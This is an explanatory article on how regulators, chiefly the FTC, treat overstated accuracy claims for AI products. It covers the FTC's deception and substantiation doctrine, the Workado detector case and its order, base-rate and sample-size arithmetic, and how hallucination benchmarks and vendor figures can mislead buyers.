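# Regulatory action against overstated accuracy claims in AI products

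## What an AI accuracy claim is and when it is deceptive

An accuracy claim is any express or implied statement about how often an artificial intelligence (AI) product is right or how well it does its task. Some accuracy claims are false, and some have no relevant test behind them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3 percent accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the underlying model's best published result on a mix of human and AI non-academic writing was 74.5 percent, and the model caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025).

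Whether a gap like that breaks the law depends on what buyers understood the figure to mean and what evidence the seller had when publishing it. Many accuracy claims don't include a figure.

### Kinds of accuracy claim

A number, such as "98 percent accurate", is the easiest accuracy claim to recognise, and the easiest to check once someone has specified what it is a percentage of.

Other sellers compare the product with a human professional, claiming that it drafts contracts as well as a lawyer or reads scans as well as a radiologist. Like a numerical claim, this can be tested, by giving the same work to the software and the professional and comparing the results. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) mostly criticizes the FTC's recent thinking on AI, but it treats a claim that software replaces a lawyer as an express, falsifiable claim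 to which the ordinary law applies without change.

A product name or slogan can also suggest a capability. A company that calls its software a "fact checker" suggests to buyers that it checks facts, even if the company never says how well. How much buyers can infer from such a name is open to argument, and names and slogans cause much of the difficulty in this area of law.

A seller can also mislead by staying silent about known errors. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported output as fact. A seller may know that its transcription tool adds sentences nobody spoke and leave this out of the brochure. Such an omission misleads only in combination with something else, usually a belief that the buyer already holds or that the rest of the brochure has encouraged.

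The company that makes an accuracy claim may not have built the technology. A developer builds an AI model or system, a deployer puts it to use with customers, patients or clients, and a user reads the output and acts on it. One company can be both developer and deployer, but often the two are separate. Workado's detector, for example, ran on a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. A deployer that advertises the accuracy of someone else's model is making the claim itself and needs evidence for it.

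Several parties can act against a false accuracy claim. Consumer agencies such as the FTC can investigate a company and bring a case. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection statutes. Self-regulatory bodies set up by the advertising industry review advertisements and press companies to change or withdraw them. Competitors can sue over false advertising that loses them business, customers can sue to recover money they lost because of a false claim, and investors can sue when a company has misled them about what its AI can do. These parties use different laws, but American lawyers take much of the vocabulary for all these laws from the FTC.

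### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce but does not define "deceptive". The FTC (1983) defined it in a letter to a congressional committee, now known as the Policy Statement on Deception, which drew the main principles from decades of decided cases. Under that statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

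Two commissioners dissented from the letter, but the test has lasted. In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) criticize the FTC's (2026) proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, though they treat the same three elements as settled law and cite federal appeals courts for them. They also note that the FTC need not show that a claim deceived any particular customer. Sayyed points out that the seller's motive does not matter either, so a company that sincerely believed its false number is still liable for it. The same rules apply to AI. The lawyer Laura Kim quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as wanting the agency to enforce existing law when AI plays a part "no differently than when it does not."

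#### What the advertisement communicates

The FTC begins its analysis by identifying the representations in an advertisement, as it explained in its policy on food advertising. Express claims need no interpretation because the wording states them directly. An implied claim is a message that reasonable people take from an advertisement even though the wording doesn't state it. The classic example is an old label for Listerine mouthwash, which put the phrase "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line about bad breath, colds and sore throats. The label never said that the mouthwash cured colds, but the FTC held that the two phrases together conveyed that claim. An AI company that prints a benchmark score beside a photograph of a doctor studying a scan invites a similar inference.

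The FTC can often find an implied meaning by reading the whole advertisement and judging the net impression it leaves. When the advertisement does not settle the matter, the agency needs outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as a survey, expert opinion, testimony from buyers, or a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they understood it to mean. In one case, the complaint alleged that buyers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska would take them for handmade work by Alaska Natives. The FTC dismissed the complaint because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this.

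The FTC and its critics disagree about how far the agency can rely on an advertisement alone to decide what it implies. Sayyed cites a 1992 appeals court ruling about the food company Kraft, under which the agency can do without outside evidence only if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. The 1983 letter is somewhat more relaxed in tone and says the advertisement alone would "often" be enough. This disagreement can decide a case about a slogan, but it hardly matters when the claim is a number.

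#### What the seller leaves out

An omission is deceptive when it leaves buyers with a false belief that they got from the seller's words or from the sale itself. According to the FTC, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold, so a seller that doesn't disclose that it is unfit has misled the buyer. Omitting information that would help buyers is not always deceptive.

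This leaves a wide middle ground for AI products. A legal research tool that invented half of its citations would be unfit for its purpose, but one that invented a citation in every thousand might well be fit, and lawyers might expect an occasional error anyway. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the agency's present view in similar terms. Wrong outputs alone do not necessarily raise a problem under Section 5, but a company can deceive people by misrepresenting how likely they are.

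#### The reasonable consumer

If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, though the FTC did not put a percentage on that phrase. The seller is not liable for unreasonable readings, such as the FTC's stock example of believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

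When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges a claim by how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. It assumes that doctors reading a drug advertisement have medical knowledge, and it recognizes that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to claims of a cure. The same accuracy figure can therefore mislead one audience but not another. Radiologists know that "94 percent sensitivity" means the share of real cases that a test catches, and that it does not measure false alarms. Someone who sees "94 percent" on a symptom-checking app may well take it as the chance that the app's answer is right.

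#### Puffery

The FTC generally does not act against puffery, which is exaggerated or vague praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also tends not to bring cases over purely subjective matters such as taste or appearance. In an older decision quoted in the 1983 letter, the agency described puffery as statements that neither it nor consumers would expect to be documented. For example, consumers would not expect a company to have test results supporting "you'll love it".

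Strong language is not automatically puffery, though. One seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that no one would take the phrase literally. The FTC rejected the argument. It accepted, in effect, that nobody expected a miracle, but found that the phrase, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, gave people more reason to believe that this antenna was better than others. The FTC can also act on an opinion, even one labelled as such, if the seller does not honestly hold it or if listeners reasonably hear it as fact.

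#### Why fine print does not cure a headline

An accurate sentence lower down the page may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. When the grocery chain Giant Food pointed to a disclaimer in small type, the FTC agreed with its hearing examiner that very few readers would bother to read it. In the Listerine case, the advertiser stated that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them, and the FTC held that such routine disclaimers did not correct the false message. A seller who attracts a buyer with a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying, and a money-back guarantee is no defence.

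The FTC has sometimes accepted disclosures in small type, however. Litton, an oven maker, ran advertisements describing a survey as one of independent service technicians, when it covered only agencies that Litton had authorised. Fine print could not correct that. But the FTC accepted a fine-print disclosure in the same advertisements that some technicians serviced only Litton and one other brand, because the point was of limited relevance. In another case, the text of a contest advertisement corrected a misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text.

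The pattern applies fairly directly to AI. A small disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes" under a large "98 percent accurate" does not contradict the number or give the reader a way to adjust it, so the reader still believes 98 percent even if the true figure is 75.

#### Materiality

Materiality is rarely an obstacle in a case about accuracy. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers did not care about. It presumes the same of implied claims that the seller intended to make, and of information about health, safety or a product's central characteristics, including whether it works. Sellers can offer evidence to rebut these presumptions. The agency promised to take "special caution" with other implied claims, and it may need proof that buyers care about them, such as a survey or a higher price for the product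 with the advertised feature.

In a 1965 decision, the FTC found it material that the J.B. Williams Company's remedy for tiredness helped only the small minority of people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. A similar problem is common with AI tools, when a seller advertises software for every type of input but it works well on only one narrow type.

Even when all the elements are present, the agency may decide not to sue. It looks closely before bringing a case over a cheap, frequently purchased product that consumers can easily evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat business has little to gain from lying. Sayyed argues that many general-purpose AI services fit this description because they are inexpensive, constantly used and constantly compared in public. He grants that some outputs are harder to judge than others. This seems to be the weak point in his argument, since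 people can judge a chatbot's birthday poem for themselves but usually ask about drug interactions because they don't know the answer.

### Substantiation

Apart from the rule against misleading claims, an advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. This rule, called substantiation, dates from a 1972 FTC decision about the drug company Pfizer, which had advertised that a sunburn remedy would "anesthetize nerves". BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* recounts that the FTC's complaint alleged that the advertisements falsely implied the backing of well-controlled scientific tests, but did not challenge the truth of the claim itself. The commissioners did not accept that precise theory, but they held that an advertiser violates Section 5 if it lacks a reasonable basis for a claim when it publishes the claim. They added that this was so whether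 or not the claim was true, and a 1973 law review comment, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, singled out that passage as a warning to the industry.

A company can be punished for a true claim if it had no good grounds for making it. The FTC (1984) explained why in a later policy statement. A company that makes an objective claim also implies that it has good grounds for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A company that guesses at 95 percent and turns out to be right has still told its customers that it knew something it did not know. The rule also has a practical basis, since a single buyer can hardly test a product before paying for it, while the seller can test once for all buyers.

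How much evidence counts as a reasonable basis varies from claim to claim. Hobbs, who helped draft the Pfizer opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, describes its approach as a sliding scale that came out of an economic analysis of costs and benefits. If the seller has named its evidence, as in "tests prove", it must have at least that evidence. Otherwise the FTC weighs

- the type of claim and the type of product,
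- the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true,
- the cost of developing the evidence,
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

Accuracy claims for software that tells teachers which essays a machine wrote require stronger evidence because a false accusation can seriously harm a student, and testing the software on a few thousand essays of known origin costs little. These reasons apply much less to software that suggests essay titles.

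In its orders the FTC usually requires "competent and reliable evidence", or, for more technical claims, competent and reliable scientific evidence. Scientific evidence here generally means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods accepted in their field. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), which explains the Workado settlement, adds that the evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters more for AI than for many other products, because a company can quickly replace the model inside a product and leave the old test result on its website.

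A seller who publishes a claim without adequate evidence breaks the law even if proof arrives later, but the FTC may consider the later evidence for limited purposes. If it proves the claim true, the agency will often decide that a complaint is not the best use of its resources. Later evidence can also show that an apparent flaw in the seller's original test made no practical difference, or persuade the agency to write a narrower order. The seller may not use it to build an entirely new case for the claim. These limits apply to charges that a claim lacked substantiation, and the date of the evidence is irrelevant when the charge is that the claim is false.

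The FTC can allege that an accuracy claim is either false or misleading, or else unsubstantiated, as it did with Workado. The option of alleging that a claim is unsubstantiated makes the agency's task considerably easier, because it can ask to see the company's evidence instead of having to establish the product's real accuracy, which may depend on who uses it and for what.

### Three invented slogans

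Suppose a company advertises that its software "transcribes clinic visits with 97 percent word accuracy". This is an express factual claim. Doctors and clinic managers, the advertisement's audience, would reasonably take the figure to describe real visits, with drug names, background noise and two people talking at once. If the company measured 97 percent on recordings of one person reading aloud in a quiet room, the advertisement is misleading even though the figure is accurate for that test. The claim is clearly material because it is express and concerns both performance and health. Before running the advertisement, the company needed a suitable test, and a fairly demanding one because errors in medical records can hurt people.

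The slogan "the assistant that makes Mondays almost bearable" is puffery, because no one could measure it or would expect the company to have tried. If the next line reads "and it never gets a fact wrong", that line is an accuracy claim and needs evidence like any other, even though it follows a joke.

A third company describes its app as "a tax accountant in your pocket", and lawyers would disagree about whether this is an accuracy claim. Sayyed discusses a similar slogan, "Like an expert in your pocket", which the FTC had quoted from AI companies' marketing. He regards it as aspirational language that nobody could prove false, and he thinks the agency would need copy tests or surveys to show that consumers hear a specific promise in it. On this view, the tax slogan means that help is always available. The opposing argument is that "tax accountant" is much more definite than "expert", because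 it names an occupation with a known job. The app does that job, and a correct return is the main thing a buyer wants from it. If a significant minority of reasonable buyers understood the slogan to mean that the app gets returns right about as often as an accountant does, the company has made that claim, whatever else the slogan means.

The slogan alone on a billboard probably would not support a case without survey evidence. If it appeared above the words "no need to pay a professional", the comparison would be clear from the advertisement itself. The company would then need a test of its app against accountants, and a company that thought it was only writing a slogan is unlikely to have one. In 1984 the FTC accepted that firms seldom have evidence for claims they do not believe they have made, but it expects them to know how people may reasonably read their advertisements and to have evidence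 for those readings in advance.

### The European counterpart

The European Union's equivalent is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers sales to consumers. Member states have written it into national law. It bans misleading actions, which include giving false information and presenting information in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if each fact is correct. It also bans misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out or obscures information that the average consumer needs. In both cases, the practice must be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have made, a requirement roughly equivalent to materiality in American law. The directive exempts ordinary advertising exaggeration that is not meant to be taken literally. Authorities and courts can require a trader to produce evidence for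 a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Italy's competition authority has applied these rules to chatbots and their warnings about errors.

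## How an accuracy figure can hold in a test and fail in use

An accuracy figure is the result of a test, but buyers read it as a forecast of how well the product will do on their own work. Even if the seller runs the test honestly and reports the result correctly, that forecast can be badly wrong, mostly for simple arithmetic reasons.

### Test material that differs from real use

The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the model behind Workado's text detector could accurately classify only academic writing, because of how its builders had trained or tuned it, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. Such a detector learns which patterns of wording separate the human examples from the machine examples in its training material. Student essays are long and fairly uniform in style, but marketing copy is short and formulaic whoever writes it. A pattern that identifies a machine-written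 essay may therefore be missing from a machine-written product page, or may appear just as often in a human-written one.

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98 percent of essays and 60 percent of marketing copy. A seller who tests only essays will measure 98 percent accuracy. A customer whose texts are one-fifth essays and four-fifths marketing copy will get 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 60, or about 68 percent. Both figures are correct averages, but over different mixes of text. A seller who wants to advertise accuracy on "all text" needs results for each main kind of text, or at least a test set that mixes them roughly as customers do.

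The mismatch can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on one of its models, gives factual error rates for conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing mistakes, and warns that these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Such a test is useful for comparing one model with the next, but a rival who quoted the result as the rate customers should expect would also mislead them.

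### Base rates

A detector's accuracy combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it leaves alone. A teacher can't work out from these rates alone how likely it is that a flagged essay is AI-written, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted texts that are AI-written.

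If a detector with 98 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity checks 10,000 texts, of which 5 percent are AI-written, it flags 490 of the 500 AI-written texts. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,500 human-written texts, which is 190. About 28 percent of the 680 flagged texts are therefore human-written, even though the detector is right about 98 percent of all texts.

The general formula is

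share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

If the detector correctly classifies 53 percent of AI-written texts and 53 percent of human ones, it flags 265 of the 500 AI-written texts and 4,465 of the 9,500 human ones. Only about 6 percent of its flags are correct, barely better than the 5 percent expected from flagging texts by coin toss.

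The second example assumes a less accurate detector than Workado's underlying model. In the published results for that model, 53 percent was only the sensitivity, and overall accuracy was 74.5 percent. If half of the test texts were AI-written, the model's specificity must have been about 96 percent. The table applies the formula to all three detectors.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Flags that are right if 50% of texts are AI-written | If 5% are | If 1% are |
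|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 98% | 98% | 72% | 33% |
| 53% / 96% (assuming a half-and-half test) | 93% | 41% | 12% |
| 53% / 53% | 53% | 6% | 1% |

The first column helps to explain why sellers may miss the problem. In a test set that is half human and half machine, 98 percent of the texts flagged by a detector with 98 percent on both measures are AI-written. The figure therefore seems to give a teacher the chance that a flagged text is AI-written, but it overstates that chance when most texts are human-written. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide in that case. If 5 percent of texts are AI-written, a program that labels every text "human" is 95 percent accurate but catches none of them.

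### Rare errors

Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals, advertised a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). The rule of three can be used to estimate how large a test such a claim needs. If a tester checks n randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

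The rule follows from the chance that n independent outputs are all clean, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. The tester rules out every value of p for which that chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 or higher, the tester therefore needs about 300,000 outputs, all of them clean.

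A test of 1,000 outputs that finds no errors supports only a claim of fewer than 3 errors per 1,000, which is 300 times weaker than a claim of 1 per 100,000. Supporting the stronger claim takes about 300,000 outputs with no errors, or about 474,000 if the tester finds one.

Checking 300,000 notes at two minutes each would also take one person about five years of full-time work. A seller can give the job to another AI model, but the claim then depends on how many errors that model misses. If it catches only half of the severe errors, finding none in 300,000 notes supports an upper limit of 2 per 100,000. The rule also assumes that the outputs are independent, and 300,000 notes from one hospital's templates provide less evidence than the same number from fifty hospitals. A company with millions of outputs in daily use could eventually collect enough of them, but it couldn't rely on complaint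 counts, which leave out errors that users don't notice.

### What counts as an error, and out of how many

A company can report a lower error rate by counting only the worst errors. Suppose reviewers find mistakes in 2,000 of 100,000 clinical notes and class one mistake as severe. The company can truthfully report either an error rate of 2 percent or a severe error rate of 0.001 percent. A doctor who sees only the second figure may not realise that one note in fifty needs correcting.

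An accuracy figure can miss faults in answers that contain no false statement. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) treats oversimplified answers and answers that merely please the user as forms of hallucination, and argues that regulators who concentrate on factual accuracy overlook them. An advertising rule based on such a broad definition would be hard to write, but a seller can tell buyers which faults it counted.

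#### The unit

The tester also has to choose between counting false claims and counting responses that contain one. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for models from 2025, gives both. For the model o3, 12.7 percent of claims were incorrect, but 22.0 percent of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 percent.

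The second pair of figures is close only because the response figure leaves out minor errors. On average, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, about 29 percent of responses (1 − 0.955^7.5) would contain at least one error of any size. Errors probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, so the real share is likely lower, but it could still be several times either published figure.

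Relative figures leave out even more, because they don't give the underlying error rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that responses with errors were 30 percent less common, in relative terms, than with the previous model. That could mean a fall from 10 percent to 7 or from 1 percent to 0.7. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the same model's factual accuracy as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The two descriptions are compatible if errors were already uncommon, but they would give a buyer quite different impressions.

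#### The denominator

The largest gaps come from what the errors are divided by. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, the questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and are difficult enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model has no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another AI model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

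incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it left blank or answered only partially. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right, got 4 wrong and left 1 blank would have a hallucination rate of 80 percent. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-5 had 39 percent accuracy and an 81 percent hallucination rate. These add up to more than 100 because they are shares of different totals. GPT-5 failed to answer 61 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of those, or about 49.

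The same conversion works for newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, also has a net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 68 percent accuracy and a net score of 46, so it gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, so 11 percent of its responses that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than refusals to answer. If w is the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, the number of correct ones is 54 + w, so w = 0.11 × (100 − 54 − w), or about 4.6. These conversions assume that each model's figures come from the same run, and rounding may shift them by a point or so.

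| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | about 59 |
| Incorrect | about 22 | about 5 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | about 10 | about 37 |
| Hallucination rate under the benchmark's formula | about 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Google's model but also gives almost five times as many wrong answers. Google and Anthropic could each use these results to advertise their own model as the better one, depending on whether the buyer would rather have a wrong answer or none. The questions are also unusually hard, so the results don't predict how often either model is wrong about everyday matters.

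Two error rates published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 differ widely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 4.2 percent on an internal hallucination benchmark, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51 percent on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience. Assuming, for illustration, that Astra answered 60 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, 51 percent of the remaining 40 would be about 20 wrong answers per 100. That is still nearly five times OpenAI's rate, but the two benchmarks use different questions and probably define errors differently.

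Outsiders can't take the comparison much further. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's system card contains hardly any detail about the internal benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the result is. With 500 items, a result of 4.2 percent would mean 21 errors, and the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3 and 6 percent. With 5,000 items, the range would narrow to roughly 3.7 to 4.8 percent.

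### Models and settings that change

Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had briefly changed Astra's error rate from 4.2 percent to 2 percent on launch day. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the test run. Two points of noise is about half of a 4.2 percent error rate, though it would hardly affect a score of 97 percent.

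Scores can depend heavily on the settings used in a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9 percent with an especially capable harness (the tools and software around the model) and 63 percent with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI disclosed in footnotes to its announcement that the scores it reported were the best at any level of reasoning effort, and that ChatGPT's output might differ slightly from that of the versions tested. A customer on a cheaper plan or a lower effort setting may never use the configuration that produced the announced scores.

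When the model behind a product changes, the deployer can't assume that the new model is at least as good at the job the old one was tested on. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra had a lower hallucination rate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (51 percent, down from 92), but did worse on a benchmark of practical tasks from 44 occupations. A deployer selling help with such tasks would have needed a new test.

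Developers also find mistakes in their own tests. Nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its results on a set of health conversations because it had run the original evaluation with the wrong configuration. It recorded the date and the reason in a change log, so a deployer who had quoted the old numbers could at least find out that they needed correcting.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

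*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Stanford University, is the best-known independent check of accuracy claims for a professional AI product. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, another legal technology company, was telling lawyers that its assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. According to the study, none of the three had published evidence for these claims.

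The companies were confident because their products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a database for relevant documents and then passes them to a language model along with the user's question. The model can then work from the text of a case instead of what it learned in training. Either step can fail. The search may return a case that uses similar words but comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a later court has overruled, and the model may misread a good document. There may also be no document that settles a new legal question.

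Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal queries and registered them before running the test. They ran the queries on three legal research products (LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. A response that declined to answer or gave no proper support counted as incomplete.

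The three legal products hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the queries, less often than GPT-4 did. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 percent accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. With about 200 queries, the margin of error is roughly five or six percentage points, so these results are too far from "hallucination-free" to be due to chance.

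The vendors' best defence is the wording of their claims. LexisNexis promised hallucination-free *linked citations*, and a link can lead to a real case even when the answer misdescribes the law. In a trial query before the main test, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A link to *Casey*, a real case, would satisfy a narrow reading of the promise. The researchers acknowledge that companies may define hallucination differently from most people. The FTC's test, however, would be what lawyers reasonably took the phrase to mean, and many would probably have taken it to mean that they could rely on the answer.

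A vendor could also object to the choice of product and questions. Ask Practical Law AI answers only from Practical Law's own expert resources, so it may give an incomplete answer to a query outside that collection, which does not show that it is bad at its intended job. The researchers added Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters's main research product, in a June 2024 revision, but it did no better. They had also designed the queries to expose weaknesses, so 17 to 33 percent is not an estimate of how often the tools misled lawyers in ordinary work. The objection is reasonable against anyone who quotes the figures as an everyday error rate, but it is much weaker as a defense for a seller who promised no hallucinations at all, because a few counterexamples refute that promise.

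These figures describe products and underlying models from the first half of 2024, and later tests have measured different things. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate below 1 percent for GPT-5.2 with web browsing on legal and regulatory questions, but the prompts were representative of ordinary ChatGPT use and an AI model graded the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a harder current test, based on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, in which models produce legal documents for 120 private tasks. A task scores zero if the work contains any material hallucination. Neither test reruns the Stanford queries on the vendors' current products, so neither can confirm or refute any accuracy claim LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters makes today.

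### What a well-supported claim would state

Buyers can judge an accuracy figure only if they know how the seller arrived at it. A well-supported claim would state

- the task, as narrowly as the seller tested it;
- the test set, including where the material came from, how closely it resembles customers' own and, for a detector, what share of it was AI-written;
- the sample size and the margin of error, or the upper limit if the testers found no errors;
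- the definition of an error, including its severity, the unit, the denominator and who or what did the grading;
- the model version and settings, such as whether it could search the web;
- the date of the test, with a note of any later revision.

Texas required part of this from Pieces. The company must disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metric it advertises, Law360 reported. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he would also like developers to explain what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

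The seller of a hypothetical text detector could explain its accuracy in three sentences: "In September 2026 we tested version 3.2 on 4,000 English marketing texts, half written by people and half by four AI models. It flagged 91 percent of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the human ones. If 1 in 20 of your texts is AI-written, about 6 in 10 flags should be right." The last sentence would probably lose the company some sales, but a teacher or an editor needs that information before accusing anyone.

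## FTC cases over what AI products can do

The FTC's most detailed examination of an AI accuracy figure is its case against Workado, which advertised a figure of 98 percent. Customers had no way to tell that the figure came from research abstracts. The FTC found this by comparing the company's advertisements with test results that were already public. Its other AI cases mostly concern claims without a percentage, such as a promise that software works like a lawyer.

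### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, put a free version of its detector online in November 2022. From September 2023 to August 2024 it also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. The detector highlighted the sentences in a customer's text in red, orange or green, depending on how machine-written they seemed. According to the FTC, the company aimed it mainly at marketers, students and other writers, including people who had used AI and wanted to rewrite whatever sounded robotic. In one advertisement, the company presented false alarms as a feature, saying the tool would "even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

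Workado ran no test of its own and took its accuracy figure from the Norwegian students who had built the underlying model. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado used their results for academic text. They had also published much lower figures for non-academic text, 74.5 percent overall and 53.2 percent on AI-written examples. Workado also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and that it recognised writing from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The students had used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries in training, and all their machine-written text came from ChatGPT.

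The FTC charged only the 98 percent claim as a violation. It described the statements about training data but did not charge them separately, perhaps because they mattered mainly as support for that claim.

The FTC was less careful with the figures in its publicity. Its April 2025 press release gave the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53 percent, and Chris Mufarrige, head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53 percent was only the model's sensitivity, and a coin would also flag half of human-written texts, probably far more than the model did. The complaint limits the comparison to a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected. The gap between 98.3 and 74.5 percent was large enough to support the case.

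#### What the order requires

The final order, dated 21 August 2025, lasts for 20 years. Under its terms, Workado must

- make no claim about how well any AI-detection product works unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it, both when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it;
- keep the data and documents behind that evidence;
- email its detector subscribers a notice worded by the FTC, within 180 days for those it already knows of, and report on the mailing under penalty of perjury;
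- give the order to its officers, managers and relevant staff and collect signed receipts;
- file a sworn compliance report after one year and in each of the next three, and tell the FTC within 14 days about a change in its structure or a bankruptcy filing;
- create certain business records for ten years and keep each for five, including advertisements and any complaints or tests that cast doubt on a claim;
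- answer the FTC's written requests within ten days, allow interviews with willing staff, and accept that investigators may pose as customers.

The second duty comes closest to describing a good test. Workado must keep records of where the test texts came from, how it kept training texts out of the test, and why it thinks the test suits the product's expected uses. It must also keep any confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong answers separately for human and AI texts. Such a table would have shown that the model missed nearly half of the AI texts.

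Workado pays nothing under the order, and its customers get no refund. The email tells them that, according to the FTC, the company had no proof for its 98 percent claim, and adds the company's hope that they will "use the tool as a guide". It doesn't mention the 74.5 or 53.2 percent figures, so a customer who had used the detector to reject a writer's work would not learn from the email how often the tool was wrong.

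The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), published in May for public comment, described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, although its first provision still refers to one by title, probably a leftover from a draft. The requirement would have let customers and competitors check the evidence, which Workado now has to show only to the FTC.

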